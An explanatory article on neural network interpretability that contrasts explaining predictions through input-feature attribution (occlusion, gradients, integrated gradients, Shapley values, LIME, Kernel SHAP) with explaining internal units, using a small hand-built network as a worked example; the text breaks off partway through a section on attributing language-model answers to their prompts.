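# Explaining Neural Networks Through Input Features or Through Internal Units

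## What the two families explain

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers decide how the steps fit together, but a training procedure sets the numbers they use, adjusting them repeatedly until the network produces the right outputs on example data. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 62 million of these numbers. Someone with a copy of such a network can look up every number in it and still not know why it labeled one photograph "dog" and another "wolf".

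*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to provide explanations "in understandable terms to a human". Engineers want such explanations so they can trace failures to their causes. People affected by an automated decision may have a legal right to contest it, which is hard to do without an explanation. Scientists who train a network on genomic or astronomical data want to know what patterns it learned that older models missed.

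Many methods for explaining neural networks fall into two families. One family scores the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, by how much they mattered to the output. The other describes what each part of the network responds to and what it adds to the output.

### Layers, weights and activations

A network takes its input as a list of numbers. For an image these can be the brightness values of the pixels; for text, each word or word fragment (a token) becomes a short list of its own. The basic working part is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

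a = σ(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b)

Training sets the weights and the bias, which then stay the same for every input. The result a is the neuron's activation. It depends on the input as well as the weights and bias, so it changes from input to input.

A common choice for σ is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative values into zero and leaves other values unchanged. For example, ReLU(−3) is 0 and ReLU(2) is 2. A neuron with a ReLU outputs zero until its weighted sum rises above zero, so the bias sets a threshold. Without a nonlinear function like this, stacking neurons would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

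A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same input numbers. Each layer passes its activations to the next, up to the output. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. Image networks often use convolutional channels, which apply one small set of weights at every position in the picture and produce an activation at each. Most large language models are transformers, which alternate layers of neurons with layers that move information between tokens. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the neuron part of a transformer as a layer of weighted sums, a function σ, and a second layer of weighted sums. The original transformer used ReLU for σ, and several later models use gated variants. A "node" or "unit" is any internal part that takes a value for each input, whether a neuron or a channel.

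### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. Two hidden neurons read them, and the output is a weighted sum of the two:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1)

y = 4·h1 + h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The bias of −1 keeps h1 at zero unless both inputs are 1. The other neuron, h2, copies x1. So the output is 1 when only x1 is on, 5 when both inputs are on, and 0 otherwise. The network is a small version of a transformer's neuron block, with two hidden neurons instead of thousands. Its weights were chosen by hand rather than learned in training, so we know exactly what it computes and can easily check whether an explanation of it is correct.

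### Which input mattered, and what a unit does

Suppose the input is (1,1) and the output is 5. One way to explain the output is to switch off each input in turn and measure how far the output falls. Switching off x2 lowers it to 1, a drop of 4, and switching off x1 lowers it to 0, a drop of 5. Both inputs mattered, and x1 mattered somewhat more. The drops add up to 9, which is more than the output of 5, and researchers have devised several formulas to deal with this. The explanation refers only to x1 and x2, so a person could produce it without knowing that h1 and h2 exist.

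Feature summarising, usually called feature attribution in the literature, explains an output by scoring input features, the parts of what the network receives. For images, the classic method is occlusion. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as covering parts of the picture with grey squares and measuring how the prediction changes. Plotting the scores over the picture gives a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions with the most influence. Researchers have some freedom in choosing what counts as one feature. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues point out that raw pixels mean little to people, so explanations of images often score whole patches, and explanations of text score words rather than the lists of numbers that represent them.

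The other way to explain the network is to examine its internal units. The neuron h1 is positive only when both inputs are 1, and it then adds 4 to the output. The neuron h2 follows x1 and adds 1. Forcing h1 to zero on the input (1,1), a step researchers call ablation, reduces the output from 5 to 1, which confirms that h1 contributes 4. This is node summarising, which means explaining a model by what its nodes respond to or contribute to the output. This term is also a description, not an established name; researchers use the terms unit analysis or component attribution. Accounts of real networks are less tidy. In their history of the field, Barez and colleagues recall researchers who read through the neurons of a text-processing network one at a time and found different neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

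The two families are about equally old in modern deep learning, and both trace back to a 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus. The occlusion method comes from that paper. Barez and colleagues also cite it as an early look inside a network, because Zeiler and Fergus developed ways to visualise AlexNet's filters and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in deeper ones.

Feature-summarising and node-summarising methods differ in what their explanations describe, not in whether they use the network's internals to produce them. Some feature-summarising methods do treat the network as a sealed box. Occlusion, for example, only requires running the network on altered inputs. But many others compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes, usually by working backwards through every layer. The calculation passes through the hidden neurons, but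 the resulting explanation doesn't describe them.

Some researchers define "explanation" in a way that includes only one of the two families. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines an explanation as the collection of features that contributed to a decision on a given example. It illustrates this with a heatmap of pixels and does not try to explain the network's "inner workings". Under that definition, the account of h1 and h2 above would not be an explanation. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues objected that this limits the word to feature importance, and their own survey covers much more.

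### The trouble with the word "feature"

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. In feature attribution, a feature is part of the input, while in much of the research on the insides of networks, it is something inside the network. Some well-known methods have misleading names because they use the word in the second sense.

Feature visualisation has the most misleading name, because it belongs with node summarising and not with the methods that score input features. It generates example images that show what a network, or a part of it, responds to. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert in the online journal Distill, described it as one of two main threads of interpretability research. The other was attribution, which scores input features. Even specialists did not use the terms consistently at the time. According to a footnote in the article,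 some earlier papers had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few items from a large learned set. Researchers call these items "features", but they are directions in the first network's activation space rather than parts of the input, so they also belong to node summarising.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, gives the older sense of "feature", an attribute that comes directly from the input data, and then defines features for its own purposes as the fundamental units of a network's representations. This shift in meaning was not accidental, since both senses involve a property of the input that some internal part of the network can represent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows how hard it is to define such a property precisely. Its candidate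 definitions include any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat"; any human-understandable concept present in the input, which leaves out features that people might not understand; and any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The last definition depends on the inside of a network even though the feature is a property of the input.

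Later work has mostly stopped using "feature" to mean part of the input. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a feature in research on internal mechanisms may be a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an element of a sparse autoencoder, or a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour). All four are internal units that a researcher can intervene on. The paper attributes this variety to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis, which seems fair. Even careful writers switch between the input and internal senses. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activation space, a few pages after describing attribution methods as finding the "input features" that most influence an output. Only the word "input" marks the different sense in that earlier description, so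 a reader who skips it will misread the sentence.

### The same line under other names

Researchers have often distinguished between explaining a network through its inputs and through its internals, usually as part of a larger scheme and seldom with the same labels. The 2020 survey by Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues sorts explanations into four types. Two of them closely match the two families here: "attribution", which assigns credit or blame to the input features, and "hidden semantics", which makes sense of certain hidden neurons or layers. The other two are logical rules and explanation by example. The survey also ranks the four by explanatory power, with rules at the top and hidden semantics above attribution. It bases this ranking on how explicit each kind of explanation is, not on experiments. Still, it makes the good point that a saliency map is only a mask over an image, and the person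 looking at it supplies the statement "the model decided this because of that region".

Zhang, Han and colleagues classify attribution methods by what they score. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input, component attribution scores internal parts of the model, and data attribution scores the examples in the training set. A component can be a neuron, a whole layer, a circuit, or an attention head, which is a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. They associate the three kinds of attribution with explainable AI, mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal mechanisms) and data-centric AI, respectively. They complain that these research communities have worked separately and given similar ideas different names. In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already described feature visualisation and attribution as isolated threads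 of research.

*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "macroscopic" methods, which relate variations in the input to the model's predictions, from "microscopic" methods, which focus on the model's intermediate states, such as neuron activations. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) makes the same division but calls the techniques "high-granularity" and "fine-granularity". Confusingly, "high granularity" here means the coarse view from input to output.

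The agreement is close but not perfect, and some methods are hard to place. Pichat and colleagues count the analysis of attention coefficients as macroscopic. These coefficients are internal quantities that set how much one token draws on another, but people often read them as scores on the input words. A method by Kim and colleagues, which measures how sensitive the prediction "zebra" is to the concept "stripes", is also hard to place. The 2020 survey files it under attribution, while Barez and colleagues put it in a middle group of concept-based methods. On the definitions used here, it is node summarising, because it represents stripes as a direction in a hidden layer, which is a combination of neurons.

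A third border case matters more because it shows how close the two families are. A researcher can score x1 and x2 for their effect on h1 instead of on the final output. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues remark that many attribution methods can easily be modified to explain a hidden neuron this way. The method uses the arithmetic of feature summarising, but it counts as node summarising because the result describes what a node responds to.

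Mechanistic interpretability is narrower than node summarising. Barez and colleagues require the analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. Showing what a neuron responds to meets only the first requirement, whereas setting h1 to zero and observing that the output falls to 1 meets both.

### Local and global explanations

Many surveys also sort explanations into local and global. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) defines a local explanation as one for a single prediction and a global explanation as one that describes the behaviour of the entire model. In its example of a bank that uses a model to decide on loans, a rejected applicant wants to know about his own case and what he could change. An executive wants to know whether the model in general relies on sensible factors. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy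 for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), which compares more than 50 earlier surveys, uses the terms in much the same way.

It is tempting to treat this as the same distinction again, with input scores as the local kind and accounts of units as the global kind. The small network shows why it is not. Each family can supply an explanation of one input or of all four:

| | For the input (1,1) | Over all four inputs |
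|---|---|---|
| Feature summarising | Switching x2 off lowers y by 4 | Switching x2 on raises y by 2 on average |
| Node summarising | h1 supplies 4 of the 5, h2 supplies 1 | h1 is positive only when both inputs are 1; h2 equals x1 |

The global score for x2 is its average effect, which is 2. Switching x2 on raises the output by 4 when x1 is on and by 0 when x1 is off, so it never raises the output by 2. A global statement can therefore be correct without describing any individual case, which is a reason to keep track of whether a statement is global or about a single case.

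Full-sized methods also cover all four combinations. A saliency map for one photograph is a local explanation by input features. A partial dependence plot is a global explanation by input features, showing how the model's output changes, on average over the data, as one feature varies. A visualisation of the pattern to which a hidden neuron is most sensitive is a global explanation by units. The 2020 survey describes a local explanation by units, a method by Wang and colleagues that puts an adjustable gate on every channel of an image network and then, for one input, closes as many gates as it can without changing the prediction. The channels that remain open are critical to that input.

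The taxonomy by Arya and colleagues groups partial dependence plots with visualisations of a network's hidden layers, under global explanations presented visually. It puts saliency maps on a different branch, with other local methods. Sorting by whether a method explains through input features or internal units would instead group partial dependence plots with saliency maps.

The distinction between input features and internal units is easy to confuse with the one between local and global explanations, for a historical reason. When Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues arranged their survey as a grid, most attribution methods fell on the local side. They treated local and global as the ends of a scale, with explanations for groups of similar inputs in between. They listed no dedicated methods for local explanations of hidden neurons, noting only that others could be adapted, and they classified the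 gating method under rules. Researchers have since filled that gap. Barez and colleagues describe query-level circuit discovery, a line of work that traces how internal units combine to produce a model's decision on one particular input. So wanting to explain single cases is not a reason to choose input features over units.

Researchers still disagree about whether to explain a model through its input features or its internal units. Zhang, Han and colleagues hold that both camps apply the same core techniques to different parts: altering a part and watching the output, computing gradients, and fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour. The camps' arguments are about whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned, whether it predicts what the model will do, whether it helps people find faults, and whether it must describe the inner workings to count as an explanation.

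## The case for explaining predictions through input features

The main argument for feature summarising is that people already understand the inputs and often have some control over them. If a bank's neural network turns down a loan applicant, she can check whether the bank has the right figures for her income, her debts and how long she has held her job. She can also argue that one of these should not count, or change some of them before she applies again. She cannot do any of this with the activation of a hidden neuron. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, consider explanations of single predictions appropriate where people "need, want, or are owed" them, and give medical diagnoses and loans as examples.

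*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes a similar argument about people who have to act on a prediction. In its example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and an explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor may know nothing about the model, but she can use her knowledge of flu to judge whether these reasons are good. A list like this can also reveal that a model is right for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to correlate strongly with the outcome. A model that relied on the ID would do well in testing and badly on new patients. This is very hard to notice from the predictions alone, but an explanation would list the ID as a reason.

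A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" had a fault of this kind. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but an explanation of one prediction showed that it was based on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

That classifier was not a neural network, and the method did not depend on what kind of model it was. Feature-based methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs work on any model, including one that a company lets outsiders query but not inspect. They also let an engineer compare which features two different kinds of model rely on.

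In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a reason to leave a network's internals out of an explanation even when they are available. Two networks can have different weights and still produce the same output for every input, and accidents of training can decide which one an engineer gets. Attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, so Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two such networks should get identical attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. This requirement makes sense for someone who cares only about what a model does with its inputs, but there is no reason to accept it if the goal is to learn how the network computes its output.

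### Occlusion and gradients

Occlusion, the simplest of the methods, scores a feature by the drop in the output:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square as the replacement. Zhou and colleagues later used a patch of random pixels, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). The method requires running the network once for the original input and once for each feature.

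For the small network y = 4·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1) at the input (1,1), setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 5, while setting only x2 to 0 lowers it by 4.

A gradient map scores each feature by its gradient instead of removing it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justify this by starting from a linear model. If the score for a class is w·I + b, where I is the list of pixel values, then the size of each weight in w tells us how important its pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I0 a linear function approximates it:

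S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I0

The weights of this approximation are the gradient, and a single backward pass computes all of them. A colour picture has three values per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by the largest absolute value among its three gradients.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested whether gradient maps point at the right part of a picture by using them in the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects. The network had been trained only on labels such as "dog", without the dog's position. Using its gradient maps to separate object from background gave an error rate of 46.4%, with five guesses allowed per picture. The winning entry, which was trained on object positions, reached 29.9%. The maps therefore hold some information about where the object is. Researchers test separately whether the maps depend on what the network has learned, by randomising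 its weights.

At (1,1) both hidden neurons in the small network are above zero, so the ReLUs have no effect and the formula simplifies to y = 5·x1 + 4·x2 − 4. The gradient is (5,4), the same as the occlusion scores. The two methods agree here because the output falls in a straight line as either input goes from 1 to 0. If the function bends over that range, their scores can differ.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the gradient misses a feature's effect entirely. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives x a score of zero, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. The method therefore violates a requirement they call sensitivity, which says that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature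 must get a nonzero score.

### Scores that add up to the output

The scores (5,4) add up to 9, but the output is only 5. To see why, note that when both inputs are either 0 or 1, the small network computes

y = x1 + 4·x1·x2

Of the output of 5, 1 comes from x1 alone, and the other 4 appears only if both inputs are on. Switching off either input removes that 4, so occlusion counts it twice. With the gradient, the gap comes from the constant in y = 5·x1 + 4·x2 − 4. The two inputs account for 9, and the −4 comes from the bias of h1, which belongs to neither input.

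None of this makes the occlusion scores wrong. If the loan applicant wants to know what would happen if x2 changed from 1 to 0, the correct answer is that the output would fall by 4. But she can't read 5 and 4 as shares of the output. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that shares matter when people use the output as a quantity, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. They ask that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input x and the output at a chosen baseline x′. They call this completeness:

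sum of all scores = f(x) − f(x′)

Their method, integrated gradients, achieves this by moving gradually from the baseline to the input and averaging the gradient along the way:

IGi = (xi − x′i) × ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α going from 0 to 1

For the small network and a baseline of (0,0), the path goes through the points (α,α). In the first half of the path, x1 + x2 is below 1, so h1 is zero and the gradient is (1,0). In the second half, h1 is above zero and the gradient is (5,4). The averages are (1 + 5)/2 = 3 for x1 and (0 + 4)/2 = 2 for x2. The scores add up to 5 because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in output, whatever the shape of the function. Completeness also guarantees sensitivity, since if only one feature differs from the baseline, it must receive the whole change in output.

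In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total to within 5% of the correct value, and they advise users to check the total and add points if it is off. They applied the method to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for. For questions with numeric answers, the method gave high scores to phrases such as "how many", as it should. It also showed that the network was using the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

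Shapley values reach completeness by another route. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in output when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so average over all orders. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, and there are M features in total, the score of feature i is

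φi = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The small network's two inputs can be added in only two orders. If x1 comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and x2 then raises it to 5, so x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 4. If x2 comes first, it changes nothing and x1 then raises the output from 0 to 5, so x2 gets 0 and x1 gets 5. The averages are 3 for x1 and 2 for x2. In each order the output goes from f(0,0) = 0 to f(1,1) = 5, so the two contributions add up to 5, and so do the averages. In effect, the Shapley value gives x1 the increase of 1 it produces alone and splits the remaining 4, which requires both inputs, equally.

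| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values, the last two rows, agree here but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3), where the output is 1. Integrated gradients attributes all of the output to x1, because x1 is the smaller input at every point on the path after the baseline. Shapley values attribute 1/2 to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed from their baseline values. They admit that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

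Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only method based on a single path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that Shapley values are the only scores within the class of methods they define that satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Both proofs are correct, but they lead to different methods because they start from different sets of candidates. A uniqueness proof shows what follows from a set of requirements, and the user still has to decide whether those requirements suit the purpose.

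Shapley values also don't measure what the loan applicant would gain by changing something. As noted earlier, x2's fair share of the credit is 2, but switching x2 never changes the output by 2. An applicant contesting a decision may want to know how much a factor weighed in it, but one who wants a different decision next time needs to know the effect of a change, which occlusion comes closer to measuring.

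### LIME and Kernel SHAP

The Shapley formula requires the model's output for every possible set of features, which is more than a million sets for 20 features. Ribeiro and colleagues had proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which also gets scores from outside the model but needs less computation. It fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single input, then takes the explanation from the simple model.

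LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then makes many altered copies of the input, each with some of the parts removed, and runs the original model f on all of them. Finally it fits a linear function g to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. In symbols, it looks for the g that minimises

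Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which parts of the original it kept. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original grows, and the width σ sets how quickly. The last term, Ω, penalises complicated explanations. In practice Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of words or patches in the explanation. The coefficients of g are the scores.

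The small network's input has four possible copies, (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), with outputs 5, 1, 0 and 0. Suppose each removed input cuts a copy's weight to a third. The best linear fit is then g = −2.25 + 4·x1 + 3·x2, and the scores are (4,3). If all four copies have equal weight, the scores are (3,2). If the weight falls off steeply, the scores approach (5,4), the same as occlusion. The user's choice of the width σ can therefore move the explanation of the same prediction anywhere between the two answers in the table above.

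The fit is also inexact. With scores of (4,3), the linear function gives 4.75 at (1,1), where the network gives 5. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights were a matter of guesswork, and worked out which weights would make the fit return Shapley values. In their version, Kernel SHAP, a copy that keeps k of the M parts has the weight

(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

This weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the linear function to match the model exactly when all parts are present and when all are absent. For the small network, the constant must be 0 and the scores must add up to 5. The best fit is then (3,2). Kernel SHAP needs fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach a similar accuracy. It is one of several estimation methods that Lundberg and Lee proposed under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

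Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their approach. A model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which a list of present and absent patches cannot express. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, although a large fitting error can indicate this. Some explanations were also slow to compute. In 2016, one took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, but around ten minutes for a large image network.

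### Methods that work through the hidden layers

Some methods rely heavily on hidden activations but still count as feature summarising, because they report only scores on the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. In the small network, the output is 5, of which h1 receives 4 and h2 receives 1. A simple version of the rule, which ignores biases, then splits h1's 4 equally between x1 and x2, since they sent h1 equal amounts, and gives h2's 1 to x1, so the final scores are (3,2). Sundararajan and colleagues object that the method violates implementation invariance, and they construct two networks with identical outputs but different relevance scores. Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, uses the channels of a late convolutional layer. It weights each channel's activation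 map by the average gradient of the class score over that channel, sums the weighted maps, and keeps only the positive values. Enlarging the result to the size of the image gives a coarse heatmap.

### What counts as an absent feature

Every method that removes a feature has to put something in its place, since a network can't run with part of its input missing. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the usual replacements, called baselines: all zeros, the average of the data, examples drawn from the training data, and altered versions of the input, such as a blurred copy of a picture. They conclude that every method makes assumptions about what to substitute, and that researchers should report theirs.

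Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is close to zero. For pictures they use a black image. They warn that a near-zero output is not enough by itself, because someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network gives "elephant" a score of zero. Scores against that baseline would partly reflect the alteration. A black baseline also has a drawback. Integrated gradients multiplies by xi − x′i, the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero, even when it is part of a black dog that the network is identifying. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set the numbers that represent each word to zero, which doesn't correspond to any real sentence but worked well in their experience.

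In the small network, the choice of baseline is enough to reverse the ranking of the inputs. These are the Shapley values for the same prediction at (1,1), with different values standing in for an absent input:

| Value of an absent input | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 for x1, 0 for x2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The average, 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Each of the four possible inputs in turn, averaged | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

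In the second row, x1 is the same in the baseline as in the input, so it gets no credit and x2 gets all of it. This baseline could be sensible if nearly every loan applicant has x1 switched on, because x2 is then what sets this applicant apart. The scores explain why the output differs from the baseline's output, so they depend on which baseline is chosen. With several baselines, the scores add up to the output minus the average output of the baselines, here 5 − 1.5. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* derives the same rule for integrated gradients.

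A harder problem arises when the inputs are correlated. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to fill in absent features from data. The interventional way draws their values without regard to the features that are present. The conditional way draws only values that go with the features that are present:

interventional: v(S) = average of f(xS, X′rest), with X′ drawn from the data

conditional: v(S) = average of f(X), over cases in the data where XS = xS

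Interventional and conditional Shapley values agree if the features are independent, and otherwise they differ. If (0,0) and (1,1) are the only inputs that occur and are equally common, the interventional scores at (1,1) are 1.5 for x1 and 1 for x2. The conditional scores are 1.25 each, because each input determines the other. Deleting h1 leaves y = x1, so the network ignores x2. The interventional score of x2 then drops to 0, but its conditional score is 0.25, the same as that of x1.

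The conditional version measures how informative a feature is about the output, while the interventional version measures how the model uses the feature. The second seems more useful to someone contesting a decision, because it would be odd to tell an applicant that a factor counted against her when the model never used it. But computing the interventional version requires running the model on combinations such as (1,0) that never occur in the data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such unfamiliar inputs could distort Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages, then offer shortcuts that assume independent features or replace an absent feature with its average value. Two people who report "SHAP values" may therefore have measured different things.

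### Eight methods as one approximation

The methods above started from different ideas, such as game theory, calculus and covering up parts of a picture. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight of them do the same thing. Each fits a linear function g(x) = w·x to the model in some neighbourhood of the input and reports the weights w. In general form, the explanation is the g that minimises the average of

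loss(f, g, x0, ξ)

where x0 is the input and ξ is a random change to it. The methods differ in the changes they make and in how they measure the misfit.

| Method | Changes to the input | Measure of misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Added noise, shrinking towards zero | Difference in slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Added noise | Difference in slopes |
| C-LIME | Added noise | Difference in outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Scaling by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Difference in slopes |
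| Gradient × input | Scaling by a factor approaching 1 | Difference in slopes |
| LIME | Removal of features, weighted by closeness | Difference in outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Removal of features, with Shapley weights | Difference in outputs |
| Occlusion | Random on/off lists with a single 1 | Difference in outputs |

When the misfit is a difference in slopes, the best w is the model's average gradient over the neighbourhood. A linear function has the same slope, w, everywhere, and the mean is the single value with the smallest average squared distance from a set of varying slopes. For a tiny region around the input, the average is just the gradient at the input. For a cloud of noisy copies of the input, it is SmoothGrad, which uses the averaging to get a cleaner map. For the line from zero to the input, the result is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Its multiplication by xi appears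 because Han and colleagues measure the slope with respect to the scaling factor.

They checked the result on two tabular datasets, one on life expectancy by country and one on home equity loans. For 100 test cases, they computed explanations with existing software and again with their own general recipe, and the two sets closely matched. Grad-CAM does not fit the scheme, and neither does DeepLIFT, a relative of relevance propagation.

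Han and colleagues also propose a test for choosing among the eight methods. If the model is linear, the explanation should recover its weights. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass when the inputs are continuous. The other five return each weight multiplied by the value of its feature, so Han and colleagues recommend against using them on continuous data without modification. The test is reasonable if the aim is to reconstruct the model, but less convincing if the aim is to divide up an output, because an applicant with no debts would expect debt to contribute nothing, whatever its weight.

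More importantly, Han and colleagues prove that if no linear function matches the model everywhere, an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must be inaccurate in another. They saw this in practice when they altered the features that each method had ranked as unimportant and measured how much the output changed. The five methods that scale or remove features did best when the features were set to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added. The kind of change used in an evaluation can therefore favour one group of methods. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes a stronger objection. It argues that a local explanation reveals nothing about the model's decisions unless one can assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby.

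### From single predictions to a ranking

People who build models usually want to know which features matter overall, and local scores don't show this directly. The common solution, used by the standard SHAP software, is to average the absolute values of each feature's scores across the training data and rank the features by the result. Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers who used interpretability tools, and all ten relied on such rankings at some point in their work, for example to check that the most important features were the ones they expected.

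Averaging hides features that matter a great deal in only a few cases. Suppose the small network sees 100 inputs, with x1 on in all of them and x2 on in only one. With a baseline of (0,0), the average Shapley value is 1.02 for x1 and 0.02 for x2. These averages make x2 look unimportant, although it raises the output from 1 to 5 in the one case where it is on. If the inputs are patients and x2 is a rare condition, the developer would want to know about that patient. Okeson and colleagues warn that averaging can conceal harmful behaviour towards a particular group, such as older patients or those with certain existing conditions.

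They also suggest ranking the features by other summaries, such as the range, which is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest score. In the example above, the range is 2 for both inputs, which shows that x2 deserves a closer look. They gave seven developers several rankings of the same model side by side. As the developers noticed more of the model's complications, they became less certain that they understood it. They also worried about how long it would take to compare rankings. Some loss of certainty seems good, given how confident a single ranking can make people. But seven participants are too few to establish how common these reactions are.

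### Attributing a language model's answer to its prompt

A language model's input can run to thousands of tokens, including documents that a user has pasted in or a search tool has retrieved. Users often want to know which passage an answer came from, and researchers call the task of finding it context attribution. The simplest method is occlusion, which deletes a passage and measures how much less likely the answer becomes, but it requires running the model at least once per passage for every answer.

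Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, try to predict the effect of deleting a passage without deleting it. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones and which the model computes anyway while writing its answer. A transformer has many attention heads, and averaging over all of them is a poor guide, accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. Some heads are much more useful than others. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked a model for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal in a report of a football game, one head focused on the three field goal distances in the text and another on seemingly unrelated words. AT2 therefore learns a coefficient θ for each head and scores a passage s by

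score(s) = Σ θh × (attention from head h to s), summed over all heads

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients by deleting random sets of passages from training examples and recording how the probability of each answer changes. Scoring a new answer then requires no deletions.

They use two tests. The first removes the k passages with the highest scores and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls:

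top-k drop = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without the top k)

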